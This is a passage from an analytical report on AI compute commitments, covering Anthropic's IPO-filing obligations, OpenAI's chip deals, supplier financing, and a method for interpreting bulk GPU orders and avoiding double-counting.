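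| Signed lease not yet begun | To pay rent for a fixed term once it gets the building or machines | The handover is late or never happens |
| Delivered order | To pay for hardware or capacity it already has | The buyer pays late, or rents the chips to someone else |

This ranking is only a guide, because the terms of a deal matter more than its name. A lease that begins only if the lessor gets a bank loan is a weaker commitment than a minimum payment owed to Amazon. An option costs the buyer little, but the seller has to reserve the capacity, so other customers may be unable to get those chips even if the buyer never uses them. Many large deals combine several forms of commitment, such as a take-or-pay minimum for the first phase and an option on the rest.

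Five questions help to place a deal:

- What is the least the buyer could end up paying? "Up to $100 billion" sets no minimum at all.
- When do payments start and end? A sum spread over ten years may add little to next year's orders.
- What has to happen before the agreement takes effect? The supplier may still need a loan, a site or a permit.
- Who can leave, how soon, and at what cost? Most contracts let the buyer leave after a serious breach, which doesn't make them weak. A right to leave on 90 days' notice does.
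- Whose money pays for the hardware, and who bears the loss if the buyer stops paying?

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's stock-market filing has the answers to most of these questions for its largest deals. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its share offering had closed, bringing the company $91.6 billion before fees. That was more than the $56 billion to $63 billion it had planned a few days earlier, because it sold more shares at a higher price. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

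The company amended its filing three times before the sale, so any figure quoted from it needs a date. Forlini's total of up to $567 billion comes from the first version, dated October 26. Rijo notes that this version left the overall total blank and that the first amendment, a week later, put it at $895.4 billion, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure new orders. EconoTimes reports a total of $900.9 billion from the second amendment, dated November 10.

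| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount | Date of the filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total, stretching to 2045 | $900.9 billion | November 10 |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion | November 10 |
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $70.7 billion | November 10 |
| Conditional or terminable | $213.8 billion, out of $895.4 billion | November 2 |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. About 8% of the total is due within a year, and half is due after 2030.

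The conditional part, $213.8 billion, covers deals with "exercisable termination rights or contingent conditions prior to commencement", according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. A supplier may still need financing, a building or a regulator's approval. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this amount in the 12 months after September 2026. So about 6% of that year's bill was conditional or terminable, compared with about 25% of everything due later.

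Several of these conditions are outside Anthropic's control. The neocloud Lambda loses $34.9 billion of its deal if it fails to secure a lease on a facility. Nscale, another neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the annual value of Nscale's deal with Anthropic is about 23 times its annual revenue, so it can't pay for the hardware from its existing business.

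Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three largest cloud providers are much firmer. The table combines terms collected in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Sum | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
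| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The three minimums total $276.2 billion, or about $34 billion a year if Anthropic spreads each one evenly over its contract. The contracts set these minimums in dollars rather than chips, so the same spending would buy more computing if the contract prices fell.

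Anthropic may also buy more than the minimums. It has agreed to take additional TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which it expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this out of its table of contractual obligations because the cost depends on how much capacity arrives, its price, and whether certain conditions are met.

Suppliers' accounts can confirm a contract, but they often don't name the customer. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's filing with those of its partners and found 18 relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both sides' filings. Alphabet and Microsoft don't name Anthropic in their 2026 filings, probably because its yearly commitments equal only about 4% and 2% of their revenue, respectively. Akamai, a much smaller company, disclosed an $11.6 billion deal with Anthropic that doesn't appear in Anthropic's filing. A deal's absence from one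 company's accounts is therefore weak evidence that it is small or doubtful.

### SpaceX and the price of flexibility

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The press often multiplies a monthly fee like this by the full length of the contract to get a headline value. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes that value as the most the arrangement can pay.

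SpaceX's prospectus put the first agreement at $1.25 billion a month, which leaves about $1.85 billion a month for the second. Anthropic could leave the first in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. The minimum it would owe from October 2026 until those dates is roughly $20 billion, or a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

The sum due within a year seems to include only this minimum. The first amendment listed $69.8 billion as due. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments for the year to September 2027 at about $45.8 billion. Subtracting those and the $4.3 billion of conditional payments leaves about $20 billion. If that is the SpaceX money, keeping all the SpaceX capacity through September would add about $15 billion to the year's bill.

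Either company can end the agreement. SpaceX could take back the capacity for its own Grok models or for a higher-paying customer, and Anthropic would have three months to replace a large part of its fleet. A lender to SpaceX should treat this income as less certain than Amazon's minimum, even though the monthly payments are larger.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 but doesn't name the seller. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic. The amount also fits the contracts, because about $1.7 billion a month is between the fee for the first agreement alone and the fee at full delivery. If SpaceX was the main seller, Anthropic must classify a deal that could run until 2029 as short-term, presumably because Anthropic is committed only to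 the initial periods.

The higher price pays for flexibility. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak. A company that plans this way will usually run short of capacity and have to rent the rest at short notice. The $5.0 billion is strong evidence of how much capacity Anthropic needed that summer, but it doesn't commit the company to spending as much in 2028.

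Anthropic plans to replace some of this expensive capacity through a leasing model it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic secures the data-centre space early and commits to chips only once "our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing.

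A new Anthropic Direct site may not come with a chip order yet. Anthropic will have committed to a building of a certain size, which limits how many chips it can install, but it can still choose the model and number. Some of those chips will replace rented ones, so an analyst who adds the rented SpaceX capacity to the capacity meant to replace it will count the same need twice.

Even a firm commitment depends on the buyer's ability to pay. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two share sales brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. The total is about three and a half times what it owes within a year, but only 55% of what it expects to owe by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers, new investors or lenders.

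### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders know its commitments mostly from announcements. The best-known ones date from 2025.

| Supplier | What the companies announced | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | July 2025: 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years | Signed agreement |
| Nvidia | September 2025: at least 10 gigawatts of systems, and up to $100 billion of investment in OpenAI | Letter of intent |
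| AMD | October 2025: 6 gigawatts of chips, and up to 160 million AMD shares for OpenAI | Signed agreement, carried out in stages |
| Broadcom | October 2025: 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, by the end of 2029 | Term sheet for the racks |
| TensorWave | November 2026: 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years | Agreement, value undisclosed |

The Nvidia plan was the least binding and changed the most. Nvidia was to invest in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt into use, but it warned shareholders in November 2025 that the two companies might never sign a final contract. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the plan became a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares in early 2026. OpenAI still buys Nvidia's chips and is an early customer for its new Vera Rubin generation, so the smaller investment doesn't mean OpenAI cut its chip orders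 by 70%.

Broadcom's term sheet was also preliminary, since a term sheet usually outlines a contract not yet written. Oracle's agreement was firmer, but $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI expects to spend on all its computing in 2026. OpenAI can pay that only if its revenue or funding keeps growing quickly.

OpenAI's chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom add up to 26 gigawatts, but in April 2026 it told investors that it had identified only a little over 8 of the 30 gigawatts it wanted by 2030. Adding Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts to the 26 could count some capacity twice, because Oracle provides data centres and the chips that fill them may come from those same deals.

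Reports on OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, give several capacity figures that are easy to confuse. OpenAI has leased a campus described as 10 gigawatts. Its agreement covers up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, and the first 800 megawatts should be running by 2028 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, 2026). Nvidia's guarantee supports a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, 2026). A forecast of OpenAI's working chips in 2028 should start from the 800 megawatts.

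*Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had cut its planned guarantee from $250 billion to under $120 billion before signing it. The final limit was $105 billion. Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Some say it covers lease and power payments, but *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that it protects the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia would have to pay under a rent guarantee whenever OpenAI didn't, but a guarantee of value would typically require payment only if the buildings turned out to be worth less than an agreed sum, so a new tenant could save Nvidia most of the cost.

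The AMD agreement is moving from announcement to delivery more gradually. In *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, Dina (2026) reports that TensorWave is the first cloud provider the partners have named under the agreement. It will supply 457 megawatts, less than 8% of the agreement's 6 gigawatts, and OpenAI will be the only user. TensorWave expects to switch on the first part in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028.

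Those dates and the named chip, AMD's MI455X, make this deal more informative than most. But neither company has disclosed the price, the minimum payment or the exit terms, and it is unclear how TensorWave will finance the project. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, 457 megawatts would cost about $17 billion. TensorWave may lease the buildings, which would reduce the upfront cost, but its June funding round raised only $350 million. It will almost certainly have to borrow against OpenAI's promised payments or find other backers.

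### Suppliers that finance their customers

AMD's venture arm has also invested in TensorWave, which buys AMD's chips to serve another AMD customer. Suppliers now often help finance their customers. A supplier can buy shares in a customer, let it pay later, or guarantee its debts to others. AMD has gone further with OpenAI, which can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each as it installs more AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches targets of up to $600. At that price, all the shares would be worth $96 billion, which amounts to a very large discount on the chips.

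Three of Anthropic's suppliers have offered it money on a similar scale. The amounts in the second column are from 2026 agreements and exclude older investments and the recent share sale.

| Supplier | Money invested or offered | What Anthropic owes the supplier | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion invested, up to $20 billion more | At least $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon | $5 billion invested, up to $15 billion more | At least $110.0 billion | 18% |
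| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes | $161.2 billion in leases | 26% |

The lease figure comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Even if Anthropic draws all the money on offer, that money will cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes these three suppliers.

Amazon and Google attach different conditions to their financing of Anthropic. Amazon makes its additional money available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones in their commercial agreements. Google can hold back part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, though Anthropic has met them all so far. Google's remaining financing may also have shrunk, because the agreement reduces it by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, which it did in November.

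When rent on Broadcom's chips falls due, Anthropic can issue a note to Broadcom instead of paying cash. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. An analyst who tracks only Anthropic's cash payments would miss chips the company is already using.

Suppliers can also help by guaranteeing payments rather than lending money. Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. According to Epoch AI, these guarantees make borrowing cheaper because lenders have more confidence in Broadcom and Google, which have long records and several sources of income.

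Critics call these arrangements circular financing and argue that they inflate demand. A chip company invests in an AI lab, the lab uses the money to buy chips, and the chip company reports higher sales. Its share price rises, which makes it easier to finance the next customer. Some of the orders exist only because the seller paid for them. In the late 1990s, telephone-equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel similarly lent money to young telecoms companies that bought their products. Many of those customers failed after 2000, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the future orders.

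A supplier's stake in a customer can also become worth more than the customer's contract. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Amazon therefore has a reason to support Anthropic's growth even if some of the capacity is unprofitable.

The main defense of supplier financing is that suppliers are sharing the risk of meeting demand that already exists. A lab has to commit to capacity years before it knows its revenue, and banks hesitate to lend to a young company on that basis. A chip designer knows the market better than a bank does and earns money from each installation, so it makes sense for it to take some of the risk. Supplier financing also can't create paying users, and Anthropic's revenue is well above its compute bill.

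The reply is convincing for Anthropic's orders over the next year. Without the $26.0 billion that suppliers and partners paid for shares in November, the company would have had about $223 billion. Subtracting the $15 billion that Google and Amazon invested in 2026 and the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft promised in late 2025 leaves about $193 billion. That is 2.7 times the $70.7 billion due, so Anthropic could have made these commitments without its suppliers' money.

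The critics have a stronger case for later years and for OpenAI, whose cloud bill exceeded its revenue in 2025. If demand slows, a supplier that has financed its customer loses sales while its investment loses value. It may then have to stop financing other customers just when they need help.

Young cloud companies are the most exposed to such a reversal. Anthropic warns in its filing that some of its providers depend on outside lenders or guarantors, and that if that support disappears, it may get their capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. SpaceX competes with those companies, so Musk has an interest in saying so. If he is right, many of Anthropic's conditional deals could fail even though Anthropic still wants the chips.

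## What a bulk order means, by kind of buyer

A cloud company, a start-up and a government can place identical AI chip orders for different reasons. To interpret a report that an organisation has ordered 20,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, an analyst needs to know how much computing the buyer already has, how fast its fleet normally grows, and who will run work on the chips.

### A procedure

1. Identify the buyer, and find out whether it will use the chips itself or pass them on.
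2. Convert the order into H100e, power and money.
3. Compare the order with the buyer's fleet and with what the buyer normally adds in a year.
4. List the possible explanations: training and research, serving customers, resale, replacement of old chips, stockpiling, and supply for someone else.
5. Give each explanation a rough probability, then adjust it for evidence that fits some explanations better than others.

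*Resale* here means renting the chips out to whoever will pay, while *supply for someone else* means a particular customer has already asked for them.

People often skip the fourth step. They see a large chip order from an AI lab, think of a giant training run, and read every later detail as confirmation.

### How big the order is

Installed, 20,000 GB200s provide about 50,000 H100e and draw 42 megawatts of IT power, at 2.53 H100e and 2,090 watts per chip. They fill 278 racks of 72 chips. With cooling and other overhead, the site would need 46 to 71 megawatts.

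Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 rack, including networking, at less than $50,000 per chip, so the order would cost up to $1 billion. That is a huge sum for most companies, but it is small for the industry because Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone averaged about $1.2 billion a day in the quarter to October 2026, for a total of $107.6 billion.

The estimate can double depending on what "GB200" means, because Nvidia also uses the name for a module that combines two GPUs with one ordinary processor. If the order is for 20,000 modules, the buyer will get 40,000 GPUs, or about 100,000 H100e. Readers can usually tell which is meant from the price or the power, since 40,000 GPUs would cost up to $2 billion and need 84 megawatts. The rest of this section assumes 20,000 GPUs.

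The table compares the order with several fleets at the end of 2025. The 10,000-H100e lab is hypothetical, but it is about the size that MiniMax's and Z.ai's research spending implied in 2025.

| Buyer | Fleet | Order as a share of the fleet | Time to add this much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, as an owner | 5 million H100e | 1% | 5 days |
| OpenAI, as a user | 1.74 million | 3% | 2 weeks |
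| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 6% | 5 weeks |
| SpaceXAI | 640,000 | 8% | 6 weeks |
| Lab with 10,000 H100e | 10,000 | 500% | 20 months |

The last column uses each company's average growth in 2025. The small lab's figure assumes that its fleet triples every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025.

These baselines go out of date quickly. CoreWeave added 50 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025 and 260 in the fourth, so an order for 42 megawatts would have been most of its growth in the second quarter but only a sixth in the fourth. If OpenAI has passed 5 million H100e, as Epoch AI expected for 2026, the order is now about 1% of its fleet.

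### What it suggests from each kind of buyer

**A frontier developer.** The order suggests very little if it comes from OpenAI. It is too small to show a change of plan, and the company could use the chips for anything from experiments to extra ChatGPT capacity. Analysts may also have counted it already. TensorWave's 457 megawatts for OpenAI will arrive in stages, for example, and a report of a 42-megawatt order could easily describe one of those stages. An order from a frontier developer is informative when it covers several months of normal growth or is unusual in some way, such as including a new kind of chip.

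The same order would transform a **trailing lab** with 10,000 H100e. Renting the chips at the 2025 price for long contracts would cost about $580 million a year, which a lab with $2 billion of funding probably couldn't afford without raising more money or renting out some of the chips. The order may mean that the lab has decided to train much larger models or to become a cloud provider, as Mistral partly has. It may also mean that the lab has found a government or chip company willing to pay.

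**Hyperscalers**, the largest cloud companies, routinely place orders of this size, so an analyst learns more from their total spending than from any single order. Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks.

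A buyer's choice of chip may reflect which chips it could get rather than what it plans to run on them. One industry analyst has claimed that Google bought large quantities of Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs. If so, a large Nvidia order from Google could be a sign of a TPU shortage.

When the buyer is a **neocloud**, the analyst should find out which customer will rent the hardware. The order is five weeks of growth for CoreWeave, but it could double the size of a smaller rival. If CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, those 15 had an average of less than 57,000 H100e each. A company of that size is unlikely to spend $1 billion without a customer, and that customer's plans explain the order better than the neocloud's own.

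Sometimes the tenant is Nvidia, which by July 2026 had committed $36 billion to renting capacity from neoclouds that buy its hardware, typically over six years. At the 2025 long-contract price of about $29,000 a year for each GB200, that would rent roughly 200,000 chips, or ten orders of this size. This capacity may not have an end user yet.

Companies own most of the hardware in **government-backed projects**. Nvidia's main customers for such projects are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. It helps to know which company will own the machines and who will get time on them. Tender documents and access rules can show whether the chips will serve universities, public services or a favoured national company, though a defence or intelligence agency may publish neither.

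A government order for 20,000 chips would be large for public research. Apertus, the Swiss open model, used at most 4,096 older chips, so the government probably has many users or a much larger model in mind.

**An unknown firm** placing this order needs up to $1 billion, a site with 46 to 71 megawatts, and engineers who can run 278 liquid-cooled racks. If it has none of these, it is probably buying for someone else, and its name is of little use until the analyst finds the final user.

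### Evidence that separates the explanations

A detail in an order is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. For example, an AI lab's preference for the newest chips fits training and serving equally well, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | What an analyst would expect to find | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and research | One site, with a fast network joining all the racks | Small groups of chips in many cities |
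| Serving customers | Rising usage, and limits on customers before the chips arrive | Few customers |
| Resale | A sales team and published rental prices | No software for running a cloud |
| Replacement | Old chips leaving the same building | A newly built site |
| Stockpiling | Delivery long before the power is ready | Installation within weeks |
| Supply for someone else | One large tenant, perhaps paying in advance | A buyer whose own products are short of capacity |

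The type of chip in an order is often better evidence of who will use it than of whether they will train models or serve them. GB200 racks are good at both, so an order for them barely helps to tell which the buyer plans. An order for chips built only for inference, such as Groq's, would almost rule out training. An order for Trainium suggests that Anthropic will use the chips, since it is by far their largest user outside Amazon. An order for H20s suggests a Chinese user, because Nvidia made the chip for China and American cloud companies have no reason to buy it, though Epoch AI notes that Nvidia once sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

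A large training run needs constant communication between racks, but serving models mostly doesn't. A single large training run is therefore unlikely if the buyer hasn't ordered a fast network to join all 278 racks. Ordering one makes training only somewhat more likely, because many owners pay for such a network just to keep the option of training.

Nvidia earned $31.4 billion from networking in the year to January 2026, or 16% of its data-centre revenue. As a rough benchmark, a $1 billion order with that average share would include about $160 million of networking. But Nvidia's networking revenue includes links inside the racks, and a buyer can get the rest of its network from another company, so a low networking bill from Nvidia is weak evidence by itself.

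**One site or many.** Four sites with 5,000 chips each would suit serving better than training, though companies can train across sites if the links between them are good enough, as Google has done with Gemini. A single site is weaker evidence that the buyer plans to train. The whole order, at 42 megawatts, fits comfortably in one ordinary AI data centre, and a company that only wants to serve customers may choose one site to save on running costs.

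**Contract length.** A lab that needs chips for one training run might rent them for three to six months. A contract of five or six years suits steady work, but the provider's lenders also prefer long contracts. At 2025 prices, about 21 months of rent would cover the chips' purchase price, before electricity and interest. So a long contract may reflect the provider's loan more than the customer's plans. A short contract can mean that the project is temporary, or that the customer is short of capacity and waiting for something cheaper.

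A buyer with 50 megawatts of power ready can use the chips soon, unlike one without a site. Nvidia warns investors that customers may postpone purchases because they lack data centres or capital. Stockpiling is also expensive, since a buyer that left 20,000 GB200s idle would forgo about $48 million a month in rent at 2025 prices.

Some delay before chips are used is normal, however. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 CoreWeave owned about 71,000 H100e it wasn't yet using, more than this whole order. Most of that hardware was probably due to be installed within the next few weeks. Stockpiling becomes a plausible explanation when chips sit unused for several months and a late building isn't the cause.

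Power also helps identify orders that replace older chips. The 42 megawatts that run 20,000 GB200s could have run about 29,000 H100s. If the buyer removes those H100s to make room, it gains about 22,000 H100e instead of 50,000. Such swaps are probably rare now. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire no capacity in 2026, because demand for older GPUs is still strong.

**Financing.** Lenders usually want to know who will pay the rent, so a loan secured on a customer's contract is good evidence that someone will rent the hardware. A customer's prepayment is stronger evidence. When a hyperscaler buys with its own cash, the financing reveals almost nothing about how the hardware will be used.

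Job advertisements help most in explaining orders from small companies. A trailing lab that plans to train a much larger model needs people who can prepare training data and keep thousands of chips working together for months. A lab that plans to rent out its chips needs salespeople and customer support staff. OpenAI always has openings for both kinds of work, so its advertisements wouldn't help explain a particular order.

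### Updating the probabilities for a trailing lab

Suppose the buyer is a lab with 10,000 H100e, and an analyst wants to know what the new chips will mainly be used for in their first year. The analyst initially gives training and research a 40% chance, then learns that the lab will put all the chips in one site with a fast network and that its loan is partly secured on an outside customer's rental contract.

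> New probability ∝ old probability × chance of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true

After each multiplication, the analyst rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Every input here is invented to show the method.

| Main use | Start | Chance of one networked site | Updated | Chance of such a loan | Updated again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training and research | 40% | 90% | 53% | 10% | 19% |
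| Serving its own customers | 20% | 40% | 12% | 10% | 4% |
| Resale | 15% | 60% | 13% | 50% | 24% |
| Supply for someone else | 15% | 70% | 15% | 90% | 50% |
| Replacement | 5% | 50% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Stockpiling | 5% | 40% | 3% | 10% | 1% |

The network raises the probability of training only from 40% to 53%, because most of the other explanations also fit it. The loan has a much larger effect, because a lab that wanted all the chips for itself would have no rental contract to offer the bank.

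The answer depends heavily on the table's guess that only 10% of labs buying chips mainly for training would also have an outside tenant. Mistral does both, and others may follow because renting out part of a cluster helps to pay for the rest. If the share is 30%, training returns to first place at 42%, and supply for someone else falls to 36%. The analyst should therefore first find out how much of the cluster the tenant has reserved.

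The method also assumes that the two facts are independent under any given explanation. Two newspaper stories based on the same loan document count as one piece of evidence, so multiplying by both would make the analyst far too confident.

### What the cluster could train

> 50,600 H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 30% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations

The cluster could do this many 8-bit operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation. That is about 70 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 and nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the same utilisation, the owner could match Grok 4's training computation in a little over six months.

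Assuming 30% of the 8-bit peak is optimistic for a developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic, because it equals 60% of the 16-bit peak. At 20% of the 8-bit peak, the total falls to about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

Even the lower figure gives regulators a good reason to ask the owner about its plans. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. At 30% utilisation, the cluster could reach California's threshold in about 39 days and the EU's in about four.

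But the calculation can't show what the buyer plans to do with the chips. The result is the same for any owner of 20,000 GB200s, including a company that bought them to recommend videos. It is equally likely whatever the chips are being used for, so it shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the possible uses. The same cluster could instead serve a model with 200 billion active parameters, processing roughly 0.5 to 2 trillion tokens a day under the earlier serving assumptions.

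Epoch AI estimates that the world had enough working compute at the end of 2025 for more than 300 clusters of this size, with probably more than half of that compute outside the five largest developers. Most hardware capable of a run of 10²⁶ operations is never used for one.

A small order doesn't rule out a large training run either. OpenAI could combine the new chips with others it already uses, and even a company with no other hardware could run the cluster for longer than 90 days.

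### Counting one chip several times

If Oracle buys the 20,000 chips through a server maker and rents them to OpenAI, an analyst who adds up the three companies' reports gets 60,000 chips, or about 150,000 H100e. The reports may be several months apart, which makes them look like separate orders.

In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Those chips count toward Nvidia's sales, Oracle's purchases and the capacity OpenAI rents, but a world total should include them only once. Nvidia's annual report mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that contributed to Nvidia's revenue by renting from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI. Adding OpenAI's share to those of the cloud companies would double-count the chips they bought to serve it.

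The reported price was also suspicious because it comes to $100,000 per chip, at least twice what Epoch AI considers typical. The price would make sense if each "GB200" were a module with two GPUs. But the order would then total 800,000 GPUs, which would need about 1.7 gigawatts of IT power, more than the roughly 1.2 gigawatts planned for the site. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may have included other equipment or a later expansion.

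The chips arrived more slowly than the headline suggested. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 were in place by September 2025 and that the 400,000-chip phase was still unfinished in April 2026. Counting the whole order as working capacity in September 2025 would have overstated the site's compute by a factor of four.

The best way to avoid counting the same chips twice is to count at only one level of the chain. An analyst can count chips by owner to get a world total, but it is better to count them by user when comparing labs. Two reports that give the same site, chip model and power figure usually describe the same chips.

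### Duplicate orders in a shortage

When chips are scarce, a buyer that needs 20,000 chips may order 20,000 from each of three server makers, take the first delivery, and cancel the other two orders. The extra 40,000 chips are never made, unlike those at Abilene. Each supplier sees a real order, so demand looks three times as large as it is.

Networking equipment makers had this problem during the internet boom. Cisco's customers placed duplicate orders because they feared long waits, then cancelled them when supply improved and the economy slowed. In 2001, Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of excess inventory.

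AI chip buyers can also place duplicate orders and cancel the extras. Nvidia says in its 2026 annual report that customers can generally cancel, change or delay purchases with little notice and no penalty. It doesn't publish a cancellation rate, so outsiders can't tell how common duplicates are. They may be less common than at Cisco, because only a few companies can build the newest racks and Nvidia can compare the orders they pass on. Prepayments and deposits also discourage duplicates.

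Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. The increase reflects Nvidia's confidence in demand, which is based partly on what customers say they will buy. If some of that demand is duplicated, Nvidia's commitments will be too high as well.

For an outsider, the best check on an order is how much power the buyer will have. Sixty thousand GB200s would need about 125 megawatts, so a buyer that expects to have only 50 megawatts can't install them all. This check works less well for sites where construction hasn't started, because developers also duplicate power requests. They may ask several utilities for a grid connection and build in only one place.

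A cancelled chip order isn't necessarily a duplicate. Some of the large Blackwell orders from 2024 were cancelled or delayed because the first GB200 racks overheated. The cloud companies still needed computing power, and Epoch AI presumes they also bought older Hoppers and the newer B300.

### Nvidia's "direct customers"

In August 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Two mystery customers alone were responsible for nearly 40% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue* that two buyers accounted for 23% and 16% of Nvidia's sales. Both were direct customers, a group that includes manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta and integrators such as Dell (Newsio, 2025). They were therefore not necessarily Microsoft and Meta, and each may have been building servers for a dozen cloud companies.

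A direct customer's share of Nvidia's revenue doesn't show how many chips that customer will use, but news reports keep misreading it. Fortune (2024) used direct-customer figures to dispute a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that demand was "relatively diversified". In October 2026, EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* still treated the 16% share as a measure of one buyer's importance. Nvidia does depend on that customer to some extent, because losing a large server maker would disrupt deliveries.

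Nvidia lists cloud providers and AI model makers among its direct customers, and some direct customers build systems for their own use, so not every direct customer is a middleman. Readers can't tell from the filings which kind an anonymous customer is.

Direct customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue can change sharply even when the chips go to much the same users. Three direct customers accounted for 54% of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. In the next quarter, only one was above 10%, the level at which companies normally have to disclose a customer. Nvidia's half-year figures imply that the other two each fell from at least 15% of revenue to under 10%. Yet its sales to hyperscale customers rose by 13% that quarter. The most likely explanation is that work moved between server makers, or that some cloud companies changed how they buy.

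Nvidia also estimates its indirect customers' shares of revenue, using purchase orders and its own sales data. Newsio reports that two of these customers each exceeded 10% of revenue in the 2025 quarter. They are more likely than direct customers to be the cloud companies that readers have in mind. The direct and indirect percentages cover many of the same sales, so adding them would count those sales twice.

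Nvidia's split between hyperscale and other customers is more useful for seeing who wants chips, though the groups can change too. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed, and it revised its earlier figures to match. An analyst comparing two periods should therefore take both figures from the same filing.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

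In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data-centre space. The space could have held roughly three to five clusters like the one in the example. Many investors concluded that demand for AI computing was falling.

The analysts' next report, in March, made that conclusion much less likely. Microsoft had dropped about 2 gigawatts of projects, which the analysts linked mainly to its decision not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work. Google and Meta had taken over part of the space, and OpenAI was getting new capacity from Oracle.

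Microsoft's own demand didn't collapse either. It spent about $110 billion on capital projects in 2025, and in September it agreed to rent capacity from the neocloud Nebius for at least $17.4 billion.

A lease is a promise to rent a building, so Microsoft could have canceled one and moved the chips meant for that site to another. The cancellations would have been better evidence of falling demand if the space had stayed empty, chip rental prices had dropped, and Microsoft had cut its total spending.

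## Checking orders whose final user is unclear

Ordering chips for someone else is usually ordinary business, as when a neocloud buys hardware for an AI lab. A regulator still wants the final user's name, because some users need a licence for the chips and others must declare what they train on them.

### Why regulators ask

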